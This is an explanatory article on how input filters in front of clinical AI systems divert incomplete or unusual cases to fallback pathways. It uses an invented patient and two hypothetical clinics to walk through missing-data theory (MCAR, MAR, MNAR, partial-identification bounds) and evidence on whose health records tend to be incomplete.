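# How input filters in front of AI systems send unusual cases down other pathways

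## What an input filter does

An input filter checks whether a case may go to an AI system before anyone uses the system's output. Hospitals, lenders and identity services put such filters in front of their models. The AI handles the cases that pass, called accepted cases. Cases that fail, called diverted cases, go down a fallback pathway, which can be a human reviewer, a simpler rule, a repeat test, a queue, or nothing.

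Joan, an invented patient, is a 58-year-old bus driver. Her doctor's surgery uses an AI system that estimates each patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and the system needs a cholesterol result. Joan gave blood in March, but the sample clotted and nobody booked another test. When the surgery runs the system over its patient list in June, the input filter stops her record because the cholesterol field is empty, and she gets no score. Her name goes onto a list that a nurse works through on Thursdays. What happens next depends on the length of the list and on whether Joan can get to a morning blood test between shifts. Her neighbour, who is the same age and has a full record, has a score by lunchtime and a prescription by the weekend.

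Joan's doctor will probably try to collect the missing information. In *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*, a qualitative study of family doctors and people who have lived with depression, most of the doctors said they would try to do this before using a prediction model, as long as it felt safe to wait. Sometimes waiting isn't possible, as with a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery described in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*. The electronic record calculated the patient's risk during anaesthesia, when the physician could no longer fill in a missing value.

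A system can also fill in a blank instead of refusing the case. The calculator for QRISK, a widely used British score for heart disease risk, fills some blanks with the average for people of the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, according to *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*. With that design, Joan gets a score the same morning, calculated partly from the average cholesterol of women of her age and ethnicity.

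### Three kinds of filter

The check that stopped Joan is a completeness check, which passes a record only if every required value is there. In *Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) reviewed 23 clinical prediction models that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends. Of the models, 57% required complete data at the point of use and 43% allowed missing values. Not all prediction models are AI, but a completeness check works the same way in front of an AI system.

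An input filter that requires complete data turns away more people when the model needs more values. Apenteng, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising prediction of mortality, stroke, and major bleeding*, applied a set of statistical models called GARFIELD-AF to the records of 486,818 UK patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The 2017 version has models for death, stroke and bleeding, and 33.7% of the patients had every value that all three needed. The 2021 version uses more variables, and the share fell to 10.9%, so a filter that required every value would have sent about nine in ten patients to the fallback pathway. Fewer might be sent there in a clinic, where a doctor could get some of the missing values from the patient.

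A typicality check passes a case only if it resembles the cases on which developers trained and tested the model. Some checks are eligibility rules, such as "adults only", and others test the quality of an image. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, the 2020 checklist known as CONSORT-AI, separates rules about the person from rules about the input data. Its example is a patient who can lie flat for a CT scan, and so qualifies for the trial, but whose scan is too poor for the AI system. Eye and skin-cancer services run these checks on real patients.

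The most elaborate typicality checks are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score how far an input lies from the training data. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, describes two built for photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Other images, such as chest X-rays, sometimes enter eye clinics' workflows, and without a detector an eye-disease model may return a probability of disease for those too.

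A confidence threshold applies later than an input filter, after the model has computed an answer and some measure of confidence. The system withholds the answer if that measure falls below a set level. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, calls a check that runs independently of the model a "separated rejector" and one that relies on the model's output a "dependent rejector". A separated rejector can be placed in front of any model, but it often performs worse because it has no information about where that model goes wrong. The order makes little difference to the person concerned, since a low-confidence answer and an empty field would both put Joan on the nurse's list.

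In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that works through a simulated consultation, asking for the history, ordering tests and proposing a diagnosis. The small language model behind the agent then rates whether the collected evidence is enough to support a diagnosis, without seeing the one proposed. Over 551 acute-care cases, the agent was right 84% of the time. When a threshold accepted only the half with the highest ratings, it was right in 98.9% of those. The published percentages imply that 85 of the agent's 88 wrong diagnoses were among the diverted cases, where it was right only about 69% of the time, so those patients depend entirely on the clinician who reviews them.

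The protocol can also divert a whole group at once. Before deployment, it tests whether the AI's answers on accepted cases in a given setting are reliably at least 95% correct. If they are not, every case in that setting goes to a clinician. Liver patients whose records lacked imaging were one of the groups that failed this test.

In a newer approach called learning to defer, a component learns from past cases whether the AI or a human should decide. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026), the component can also send a case to a human who sees the AI's suggestion.

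### Why developers use them

An error rate applies to the kind of input it was measured on. Suppose Joan's surgery bought a system that was wrong 6% of the time in a test on 20,000 people with full records. Nobody has measured the error rate for people with no cholesterol result, so it might be 7% or 40%. A filter limits the system to inputs like those in the test, where the 6% figure applies.

The range of cases a medical device has been tested on can be small or poorly documented. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from the US policy organisation Paragon Health Institute, cites a study of 903 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration had approved. About half came with reports of clinical performance studies, and for a quarter the documents stated that no such study had been done. The institute proposes software that would compare each patient's image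 with the device's training and testing images before the device runs. If the image were an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the device, seek separate confirmation of its output, or use it but trust it less. This is only a proposal, and researchers would still have to determine by experiment how different an image must be to count as an outlier. An outlier flag would mean that the device has little or no track record on similar images, and the institute notes that it does not predict failure.

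Filters that screen chatbot requests for dangerous content test whether an answer could help someone do harm, rather than whether it is likely to be right.

### Coverage and AUROC

Coverage is the share of all cases that the AI handles. It was 50% in the acute-care experiment and would be 10.9% under a complete-data rule for the 2021 GARFIELD-AF models. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that coverage trades off against accuracy, because a system can nearly always raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest cases. A system that answers one case in a thousand may be nearly perfect but useless. Overall coverage can also hide differences between groups of patients. A filter that accepts 90% of patients overall might accept 95% of those who have been with the same doctor for twenty years and 40% of those who arrived last spring.

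The other number, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a score separates two groups. An OOD detector scores every image for strangeness, and its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen strange image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% means that every strange image scores higher than every ordinary one.

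VUNO's retina detectors reached 100%, but their task was easy, since a standard retinal photograph is a round reddish disc with dark corners and a chest X-ray looks nothing like it. Results can be much worse. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a common detection method could pick out dogs as foreign. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. The training had not required the classifier to learn what separates a dog from a cat.

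AUROC also measures how well the medical scores themselves perform. For stroke within a year, the 2021 GARFIELD-AF model reached 67%, and CHA2DS2-VASc, an older score based on age, sex and a short list of diagnoses, reached 62%. All 486,818 records had the data the older score needs, so it is an obvious fallback, though it predicts stroke somewhat less well.

AUROC does not account for the choice of cut-off, the score at which the filter turns a case away. If someone chooses it badly, even a detector with a high AUROC will divert many ordinary people.

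### Unusual, hard and invalid

Unusual, hard and invalid are three separate properties of an input, and a check for one is a poor check for the others. A filter that detects unusual inputs therefore won't reliably remove hard ones.

An input is invalid when the model has no right answer to give. The chest X-ray in the eye clinic is invalid, and so is a picture of an airplane for a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog". A confidence threshold may miss the airplane because, as Li and colleagues point out, the classifier may label it with high confidence if the airplane shares the features the classifier uses to tell cats from dogs.

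An input is hard when even a model that has seen thousands like it is uncertain of the right answer. Photographs with several objects, for example, come from the same collection as the other training images, but classifiers are much less certain how to label them. When Li and colleagues used that uncertainty to distinguish these photographs from ones unlike the training data, the AUROC was only about 60%. Hendrickx and colleagues call it an "ambiguity rejection" when a system rejects a case because the model cannot reliably tell the possible answers apart for inputs like it, and a "novelty rejection" when the case is too unlike the training data.

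An unusual input is one that differs from the training data, such as a scan from another hospital's machine, and the model may still work well on it. Li and colleagues argue that in many real uses people would be better served by a model that handles such differences than by a detector that flags them. VUNO's detectors, for example, classify ultra-wide-field retinal images, which come from a different type of camera, as out of distribution. That may be right for a model that has never seen such images, but it means that a patient with an ordinary retina can fail the check because of the clinic's equipment.

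Joan fits none of these descriptions very well. Her heart and cholesterol may be quite ordinary, but her record is unusual because a test result is missing. Her sample clotted, which was bad luck. If she had skipped the test because she felt too ill to travel, the surgery could have learned something about her health from the gap. Missing-data theory treats these two situations very differently.

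### What it means for a filter to move risk

A filter can reduce total errors and still leave some people worse off. It moves risk when the accepted people gain and the diverted people end up worse off than under one of two baselines, which are using the AI system on everyone and using no AI at all.

If the AI were used on everyone, without the check, it would have scored Joan in June with a guess in place of her cholesterol value. If that guess was good enough and her risk is high, the filter has delayed her treatment by several weeks. If the guess was badly off, the filter has prevented a wrong score, and she is better off on the nurse's list.

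Before the surgery had any AI, the nurse reviewed every patient, and Joan and her neighbour both waited three weeks. With the AI clearing most of the list, Joan's wait should shrink if the nurse's hours stay the same, even though the AI never scored her. But the surgery may cut those hours on the grounds that the software now does the work. Joan's wait would then grow to two months, and the change that got her neighbour a quick prescription would leave her worse off.

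The two comparisons can give different results for the same filter, and people tend to use the one that matches their own alternative. A developer could ship the system without the filter, so the developer compares it with using the AI on everyone, and by that comparison a filter often looks like pure caution. Joan remembers the old waiting list, so she compares it with the old clinic. Her neighbour's gain also shows up mainly in comparison with the old clinic, because she would have got the same score without the filter.

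An input filter depends on its fallback pathway, but researchers often don't describe it. Under the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, trial authors should report how they handled poor or missing inputs, including any change to the patient's care. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials against the guideline. Of these, 74% met the item on criteria for input data and 63% met the item on handling poor or unavailable data, though both percentages include trials to which the item did not apply. Studies that build models report such handling less often. According to *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, only 3 of 30 such studies described what a clinic should do when a patient's data were poor or missing.

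## What missing-data theory says about requiring complete records

The empty cholesterol field in Joan's record looks the same whether her sample clotted or she felt too ill to travel. Much of the statistical theory of what anyone can conclude from data with gaps like this goes back to Donald Rubin. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps and work with the remaining values as they stand. A developer who requires complete records must answer the same question.

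### MCAR, MAR and MNAR

In missing-data theory, Y is the full data, meaning every value the record would hold if nothing were missing. R is the pattern of gaps, with R = 1 for each value that is present and R = 0 for each that is missing. Y consists of the observed values Y_obs and the missing values Y_mis. The theory's conditions concern P(R | Y), the probability of a pattern of gaps given the full data.

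Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if

P(R | Y) = P(R).

The chance of a gap is then the same whatever the values are. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result for reasons unrelated to the patient. Joan's clotted sample also counts if samples clot as often in healthy people as in sick ones.

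Data are missing at random (MAR) if

P(R | Y) = P(R | Y_obs).

When data are missing at random (MAR), the chance of a gap may differ between people, but only according to values that the record holds. In Digitale and colleagues' example, height is missing, and the chance of a gap depends on weight and sex, which are both recorded. If Joan's surgery tested cholesterol only in people over 50, the gaps in younger patients' records would also be MAR, because the record gives everyone's age. The name is misleading, since a gap that follows a strict rule can be "missing at random".

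Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of a gap still depends on Y_mis after accounting for Y_obs. Lactate, for example, rises when tissues run short of oxygen. In Digitale and colleagues' example, a clinician doesn't measure a patient's lactate because she expects it to be normal, so patients without a result tend to have lower lactate than patients with one. The gap is MAR if her expectation came entirely from the blood pressure and pulse on the chart, but MNAR if it came from how the patient looked and nobody wrote that down.

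These short formulas are hard to interpret because Y_obs depends on R. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) give a stricter version. Under MAR, any pattern of gaps must be equally probable for any two full records that agree on every value the pattern leaves visible. Seaman and colleagues also found that statisticians had used the term in two senses. Rubin's definition covers only the pattern that occurred in the data at hand, while most later authors meant every pattern that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed in print about a dataset with no gaps, in which large values, for example, could have gone missing but hadn't. Heitjan called it MAR and Diggle said it wasn't, and each was right by his own definition. Anyone designing an input filter needs the stronger sense, which Mealli and Rubin (2015) call "missing always at random"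 in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, because the filter will have to handle gaps that have not occurred yet.

Rubin concluded that MAR is enough for some purposes. An analyst who compares models by how probable they make the observed data can ignore the cause of the gaps if the data are MAR and the parameters governing the gaps are separate from those governing the data. For claims about how an estimate would vary over repeated samples, Rubin also required the observed data to be "observed at random". Later writers combined the two conditions into MCAR, a term that Seaman and colleagues note does not appear in the 1976 paper.

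### What a model learns from complete records

The rest of this section follows the notation in papers on prediction, which is slightly different. Y is now only the outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. X is the value that may be missing, such as cholesterol, and Z is everything the record always holds, such as age and sex. R = 1 if X is present, so a completeness check accepts people with R = 1 and diverts people with R = 0.

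A developer who trains and tests a model on complete records estimates P(Y | X, Z, R = 1), the risk among people with a given cholesterol, age and sex *who also had the test*. That can differ from P(Y | X, Z), the risk among everyone with that cholesterol, age and sex. Bayes' rule gives the relation between them:

Suppose a filter accepts only complete records. Let R = 1 mark a complete record, Y the outcome, and X and Z the input variables. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X, Z, R = 1) = P(Y | X, Z) × P(R = 1 | X, Z, Y) / P(R = 1 | X, Z). The outcome therefore has the same distribution among complete records as among all records with the same X and Z only if, given X and Z, the chance that a record is complete doesn't depend on Y.

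The fraction on the right compares the chance of a complete record among people who had a particular outcome with the chance among everyone who has the same X and Z. If people who go on to have heart attacks are as likely to have had the test as others with the same X and Z, the fraction is 1 and the two risks are equal.

The difference doesn't matter for Joan's neighbour. She has a full record and the model was trained on people with full records, so P(Y | X, Z, R = 1) is the right probability for her even if other people's data are missing not at random (MNAR).

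When Joan gets her second blood test, her record becomes complete, so the filter accepts it and the model gives her a score. But the model learned from people whose results were available the first time, and Joan's were not. Whether the score is right for her depends on whether the fraction is 1.

### When complete records are enough

Statisticians call an analysis that drops every incomplete record a complete-case analysis, and they usually teach that it requires data to be missing completely at random (MCAR). *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022), for example, describes it as generally justified only under that condition. The warning is sound for a simple average, because if sick people skip the test, the average risk among those who took it is lower than the average for everyone.

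A model of the outcome given the predictors needs only a weaker condition. Bartlett, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *Improving upon the efficiency of complete case analysis when covariates are MNAR*, explain that complete-case analysis gives valid estimates if R is independent of Y given X and Z, which is when the fraction above equals 1. MAR instead requires R to be independent of X given Y and Z, so complete cases can give valid estimates even when a predictor is MNAR.

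Their example is a US health survey in which some people didn't report how much alcohol they drank. Heavy drinkers may well be less willing to answer, which makes the gaps MNAR. But among people who drink the same amount, there is little reason for those with high blood pressure to answer more or less often than the rest. The link between alcohol and blood pressure is then the same in people who answered as in everyone, and an analyst who assumed MAR and filled in the gaps on that basis could do worse than one who dropped the people who didn't answer. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* gives income as another example. Whether people report their income can depend on how much they earn, but a regression on complete cases may still be valid.

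Bartlett and colleagues add that the condition is more plausible when the predictor is measured long before the outcome. Joan's cholesterol test comes years before any heart attack, so the heart attack can't have caused the gap, but the two could still share a cause. If an undiagnosed heart condition kept her at home in March and leads to a heart attack two years later, R and Y are linked, and the complete cases will understate the risk of people like her.

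Some of this literature uses "valid" more narrowly than a clinic might suppose, to mean that the coefficient for an exposure is unbiased. This coefficient expresses how strongly a factor such as smoking is tied to the outcome, and *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* sets out when it is biased. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the coefficient stays unbiased even when the gaps depend on the outcome, so long as they don't also depend on the exposure, but the predicted risks become wrong. Suppose hospital staff always complete the records of people who have had a heart attack, and half of everyone else's records are complete. The odds of a heart attack among complete records are then double the true odds. A model fitted to those records gives a patient whose real risk is 10% a prediction of about 18%, even though its coefficient for smoking is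 correct.

Now suppose that Bartlett and colleagues' condition holds perfectly. Joan is covered once she has a cholesterol result, but until then the model has no X to work with. The risk that describes her while she waits is P(Y | Z, R = 0), the risk among people of her age and sex without a result. Under the condition it equals

the sum, over every possible cholesterol value x, of P(Y | X = x, Z) × P(X = x | Z, R = 0).

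The complete cases supply the first factor but not the second, the distribution of cholesterol among people who weren't tested. Suppose the risk is 5% for women of Joan's age with normal cholesterol and 20% for those with high cholesterol, and the model estimates both correctly. If one in ten of the untested women has high cholesterol, their average risk is 6.5%. If six in ten have it, the average is 14%. A validation study of complete records could produce the same faultless results in both cases.

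The same limit applies when an AI system recommends a treatment. *A comparison of different methods to handle missing data* notes that a complete-case estimate of a treatment's effect is strictly the effect in people without missing values. The estimate holds for the whole population only if the average effect is the same in people with missing values.

### Two clinics with the same accepted cases

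Two hypothetical clinics each have 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have had the test that the AI system requires. In each clinic, 80 of those 400 (20%) go on to have a heart attack. Doctors at both clinics order the test mostly for people they are worried about, so the tested patients are at higher risk than average.

In clinic A, doctors are good at this. The 600 patients without the test are mostly healthy, and 20 of them (about 3%) have a heart attack. In clinic B, some of the sickest patients can't get to the laboratory, which is two buses away and closes at noon. Of the 600 without the test, 72 (12%) have a heart attack. Overall, clinic A has 100 heart attacks and clinic B has 152.

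A developer who collects only complete records gets the same 400 from either clinic. Every number in the validation report would match, including the AUROC, the error rate and the 40% coverage. But about one in 30 people the filter sends to the nurse's list in clinic A will have a heart attack, compared with about one in eight in clinic B. A slow list is mostly an inconvenience in clinic A, but a manager who staffed both lists the same way because the software was the same would leave many people in clinic B in danger.

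### Why nobody can tell MAR from MNAR by looking at the data

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that, in general, no analysis of the observed records can reveal which kind of clinic they came from.

Their argument starts from a model that assumes MNAR and fits the observed data well. Going back to Rubin's use of Y for the full data, the model gives a probability to every combination of observed values, missing values and gaps, and that probability splits into three factors:

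P(Y_obs, Y_mis, R) = P(R) × P(Y_obs | R) × P(Y_mis | Y_obs, R).

An analyst can check the first two factors against the data, since they describe how often each pattern of gaps occurs and how the visible values are distributed within each pattern. The last factor concerns the missing values, so only the model's assumptions support it. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with P(Y_mis | Y_obs), the relation between missing and visible values that the model gives for the whole population. This amounts to assuming MAR, under which people with the same visible values have the same distribution of hidden values whether or not they have a gap. The first two factors haven't changed, so the new model fits the observed data exactly as well as the old one and differs only in the distribution it gives the missing values.

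If the developer has no other data from the two clinics, the MAR counterpart gives the 600 untested people the same 20% risk as the tested, which makes 120 heart attacks among them. The developer's 400 records fit that figure, clinic A's true figure of 20 and clinic B's true figure of 72 equally well.

Molenberghs and colleagues tested their approach on a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the country's vote on independence. They wanted to estimate the share of people who would both turn out and vote yes, but many respondents had answered "don't know" to one or both questions. Counting every "don't know" as a no gave 69.4%, and counting every one as a yes gave 90.4%. Nine models with different assumptions about the "don't knows" gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. The missing-at-random (MAR) counterparts of the four best-fitting models all gave 89.2%, and the actual share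 in the vote was 88.5%.

The paper cites this as support for making MAR the main analysis, and MAR did work well in this survey. But only the national vote showed that. Another MNAR model, which Rubin and others had applied to the same survey, gave 78.2%, and the survey answers alone could not have shown which model was more accurate.

Using only people who had answered both questions gave an estimate of 92.9%, above the highest figure consistent with the survey data. By the published counts, 86 people had left one question open but answered no to the other, which was enough to show that they wouldn't turn out and vote yes. Dropping them as incomplete discarded that information. A completeness check in a doctor's surgery can waste information in the same way if it diverts a record that lacks a cholesterol value but shows two previous heart attacks.

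Some assumptions about missing data can still be tested despite the theorem. Analysts can partly test MCAR, for instance by checking whether people without a cholesterol result are younger than people with one. Some narrower versions of MAR and MNAR are testable too. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) examines models that rule out particular links between variables and gaps. For two yes-or-no variables, such a model has seven adjustable numbers, while a full description of the observed data takes eight, so the data can contradict the model. But rejecting one narrow model doesn't rule out the others. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, confirm that MAR generally can't be verified from observed data, and give a case in which this remains true even if the values are assumed to follow a bell curve.

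That leaves knowledge of how the gaps arose, which in clinic B means knowing about the buses. Researchers rarely seem to ask about this. In *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, Gebeyehu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) reviewed 117 studies and found only four that reported why data were missing before deciding what to do about it. Rubin had ended his 1976 paper by telling statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data far more often". Dominitz and Manski (2025) quote the passage in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*.

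### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If the data can't give a single answer, they can still rule some answers out. The economist Charles Manski has worked on this approach, called partial identification, since the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, begins with the simplest case, a population in which some outcomes are missing. Here, R = 0 marks people whose outcome nobody collected. For the two clinics,

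total risk = P(Y | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(Y | R = 0) × P(R = 0) = 20% × 0.4 + (unknown) × 0.6.

The unknown term can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total risk lies between 8% and 68%. The interval is 60 points wide because 60% of people have missing outcomes. Unlike a survey's margin of error, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. A chain of 100 clinics with 100,000 patients, 60% of them untested, would get the same interval.

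For the diverted people alone, the bounds run from 0 to 100%, so a filter supplied without information about outcomes on the fallback pathway provides no evidence about whether those people are safe.

Many statisticians have found such intervals too wide to be worth reporting. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 Cochran had decided that the resulting numbers were too large to be useful. Election polls can produce very wide intervals. In a US poll from May 2024 that Dominitz and Manski discuss, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted replied, and 54.4% of those preferred Donald Trump. With no assumptions about the rest, his support among everyone contacted was between 0.7% and 99.4%. Pollsters report something close to the 54.4% because they assume MAR, and Dominitz and Manski object that the precision comes entirely from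 that assumption.

They recommend trying assumptions of different strengths and showing what each one buys, which is a form of sensitivity analysis. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) gives similar advice. For the two clinics it might look like this:

| Assumption about the 600 untested people | Their risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 8–68% |
| No higher risk than the tested | 0–20% | 8–20% |
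| No higher risk than the tested, and at least a quarter of it | 5–20% | 11–20% |
| Same risk as the tested (MAR, with nothing else on file) | 20% | 20% |

The second row is much narrower than the first, and a doctor could defend it, since doctors in both clinics test the people they worry about. The third row is wrong for clinic A, where the true total is 10%, though it sounds reasonable. The fourth is wrong for both clinics. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

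Comparing groups can also narrow the range. In Manski's example, the chance of survival is somewhere in the range 40–70% for one doctor's patients, 20–60% for a second's and 50–100% for a third's. If all three sets of patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 50–60%. A doctors' surgery could use this method if it assigned patients to doctors more or less by chance and some doctors ordered many more tests than others.

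Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists faced a problem like that of the two clinics on a much larger scale, because only some people were tested and they weren't typical. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) combined data from Illinois, New York and Italy with assumptions about infection among the untested. They concluded that infection might be substantially more common than reported, and that the share of infected people who died in Italy was substantially lower than reported. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) tightened the assumptions about how selective testing was, step by step, and reported how far the upper bounds fell.

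Finding out what happened to the untested patients is better than making any assumption about them. Dominitz and Manski stress that only a different type of data can shrink the gap, such as tax or administrative records for people who don't answer a question about income. For a filter, that means following up the diverted cases. If the clinic picked 100 of its 600 untested patients at random and traced what happened to them, it would expect to find about 3 heart attacks if it were clinic A and about 12 if it were clinic B, which would usually be enough to tell which it was.

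### Whether the theory applies to prediction at all

A machine-learning engineer might object that this theory is about estimating the parameters of a population, whereas a deployed system only has to predict well. Digitale and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. They took the records of 886 children in an intensive care unit and filled every gap. They then deleted values in 300 ways, some MCAR, some MAR and some MNAR to varying degrees, and tested how well models could predict when a child was ready to come off a ventilator. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the mechanism did. Simple methods of handling the gaps, such as carrying the last measurement forward, did about as well as elaborate ones or better.

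The engineer is right about models that accept incomplete records. Such a model can learn what happens to people with a particular gap because their outcomes are in its training data. It can learn that children without a lactate result tend to do well, even if the data doesn't explain why the result is missing. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) describes one way to do this, which is to treat each pattern of gaps as a separate population.

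But Digitale and colleagues' test kept the incomplete records and scored the models on them, whereas a completeness check removes them. If the developer also leaves them out of the training and test data, nobody learns what a gap means, and the two clinics look alike again. The intensive care unit also suited carrying values forward. Nurses there assess the children at least every four hours, so a recent value is nearly always on file, whereas Joan's last cholesterol result, if she has one, may be six years old.

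A model that has learned from gaps in its data still depends on the reasons for those gaps staying the same. Suppose a developer trains one on all 1,000 patients of clinic A, with their outcomes, and it correctly learns that untested patients there have a risk of about 3%. At clinic B, the untested patients include people too ill to travel, and their real risk is 12%, but the model would still predict 3%. The developer could build the model without knowing why tests were missing, but has to know this to use it at another clinic.

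Predicting for one patient is in one respect harder than estimating for a whole population, which is the problem the theory was built for. Morikawa and colleagues study a condition weaker than MAR under which the usual methods still give correct answers for a whole population, and they show that the answers can be wrong for a group with a particular gap. Put in medical terms, their example has three unrelated tests, each of which comes back high in half of all patients. A third of patients have all three results, a third have only the first two, and a third have only the first. Patients whose third test is or would be high are more likely than others to stop after two tests and less likely to stop after one. These two distortions cancel out, so an analyst who assumes MAR correctly estimates that half of all patients are high on the third test. But the true figure among those who stopped after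 two is 75%, so a doctor who used the 50% estimate for one of them would put the chance of a high result too low.

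## Whose health records are incomplete

In clinic A the untested patients were mostly healthy, while in clinic B some were too ill to reach the laboratory. Both kinds of gap appear in studies of real health records, often within one hospital. The kind a filter encounters depends a lot on which field it requires.

### Sicker patients have more data

Doctors order tests when they are worried, so records fill up as people get ill. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this in 10,000 patients who had an anaesthetic at a New York medical centre or one of its two affiliated hospitals. A thin record makes anyone look healthy, so they measured health by the grade that anaesthetists give after assessing a patient in person, from 1 for a healthy person to 4 for someone whose disease is a constant threat to life. They also counted the days in the previous year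 on which each patient had a laboratory result or a medication order.

After adjustment for factors such as age, sex, diagnosis and type of procedure, grade 4 patients had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as grade 1 patients. For grade 3 patients the ratios were 3.38 and 4.78. Everyone in the sample was about to have an anaesthetic, but a quarter had no laboratory result in the whole year and 54% had no medication order.

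Hospital visits also add data to the records of people who aren't ill. Patients treated for pregnancy and childbirth had laboratory results on an average of 6.3 days, compared with 3.3 days for patients with tumours. A researcher who kept only the more complete records would probably keep a larger share of the maternity patients than of the patients with tumours.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied what the existence of a test, regardless of its result, can show about a patient's survival. They checked which of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year were alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, patients with the test in their record had clearly different odds of survival from patients of the same age, sex and race without it. Patients with the test had worse odds for 211 of those tests and better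 odds for 22.

The white blood cell count is typical of the 211. About a third of the patients had the test, and 92.9% of them were alive three years later, against 95.0% of all patients. This implies that about 96% of the people without the test survived, so their death rate was a little over half that of the tested. By that measure the two hospitals resemble clinic A. The survival of the untested may be overstated, though, because the hospitals learned of most deaths by matching patients' details to a federal death register, and they could have missed the deaths of people whose details were missing or wrong.

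The time of a test also helped predict survival. Patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am were less likely to survive (85.4%) than patients with an abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%) count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely take blood at 4 am unless something worries them, and the worry may appear nowhere else in the record. In 118 of the 174 tests where the timing or the result helped predict survival, the timing was the better predictor.

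Researchers often use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients from a Boston hospital, to train prediction models. On this data, a model given only how often staff had measured each patient, and how many hours had passed without a measurement, predicted death in the next 12 hours almost as well as a model given the measurements themselves.

Cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA are among the 22 tests associated with better survival. Doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered them at routine check-ups. People without a cholesterol result, like Joan, therefore had higher odds of dying than people of the same age, sex and race who had one. A filter that requires a cholesterol result keeps people who go to check-ups and diverts a group at higher risk. Blood gas measurements were associated with some of the highest odds of death, so a filter that required one would keep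 the very ill and divert nearly everyone else.

Some of the sickest people have almost no data on file. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, a study of how well automated searches select patients, found that a small number of deaths in the emergency department had a large effect on the estimated death rate. Someone who dies within an hour of arriving has few results on record, so a rule that requires a full set may exclude the deaths that most affect the estimate. In the study, simple constraints made the selection more accurate but also removed most of the patients.

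### Care that is split or hard to reach

Suppose a hospital across the city had measured Joan's cholesterol. The cholesterol field in her GP surgery's records would still be empty, so the filter would still stop her.

Researchers estimate how common incomplete records are from insurance claims, since an insurer gets a bill wherever the patient goes. *Continuity and Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of people taking diabetes tablets in Taiwan, explains a common measure called the mean proportion of encounters captured. It averages the share of a patient's outpatient visits that appear in one hospital's records and the share of their admissions that do. A patient who had 3 of 10 outpatient visits and 1 of 2 admissions at the hospital would score 40%.

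Real scores are lower than that. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients* applied a version of the measure to OneFlorida+, a US network that pools health records, and found an average of 20%, with 91.9% of patients scoring below 50%. Earlier studies in Massachusetts and North Carolina found averages of 27% and 26%. The OneFlorida+ researchers judged a score of 30% high enough to get 42 common diagnoses and medications about right. Since the average is 20%, at least a third of patients must score below 30%, and probably many more do.

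A low score can be harmless. People in Taiwan see a doctor about 15 times a year, often at a local clinic for something minor, so the missing visits may be mostly for colds. But a filter can't distinguish those from a missing visit for a heart attack.

Other gaps come from care that never took place. Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, cite evidence that patients who delayed or limited care because of its cost had less reliable records, which often lacked conditions the patients themselves reported. These people resemble the untested patients of clinic B. If they delay care for a condition that is getting worse, their records are sparse while their risk is high.

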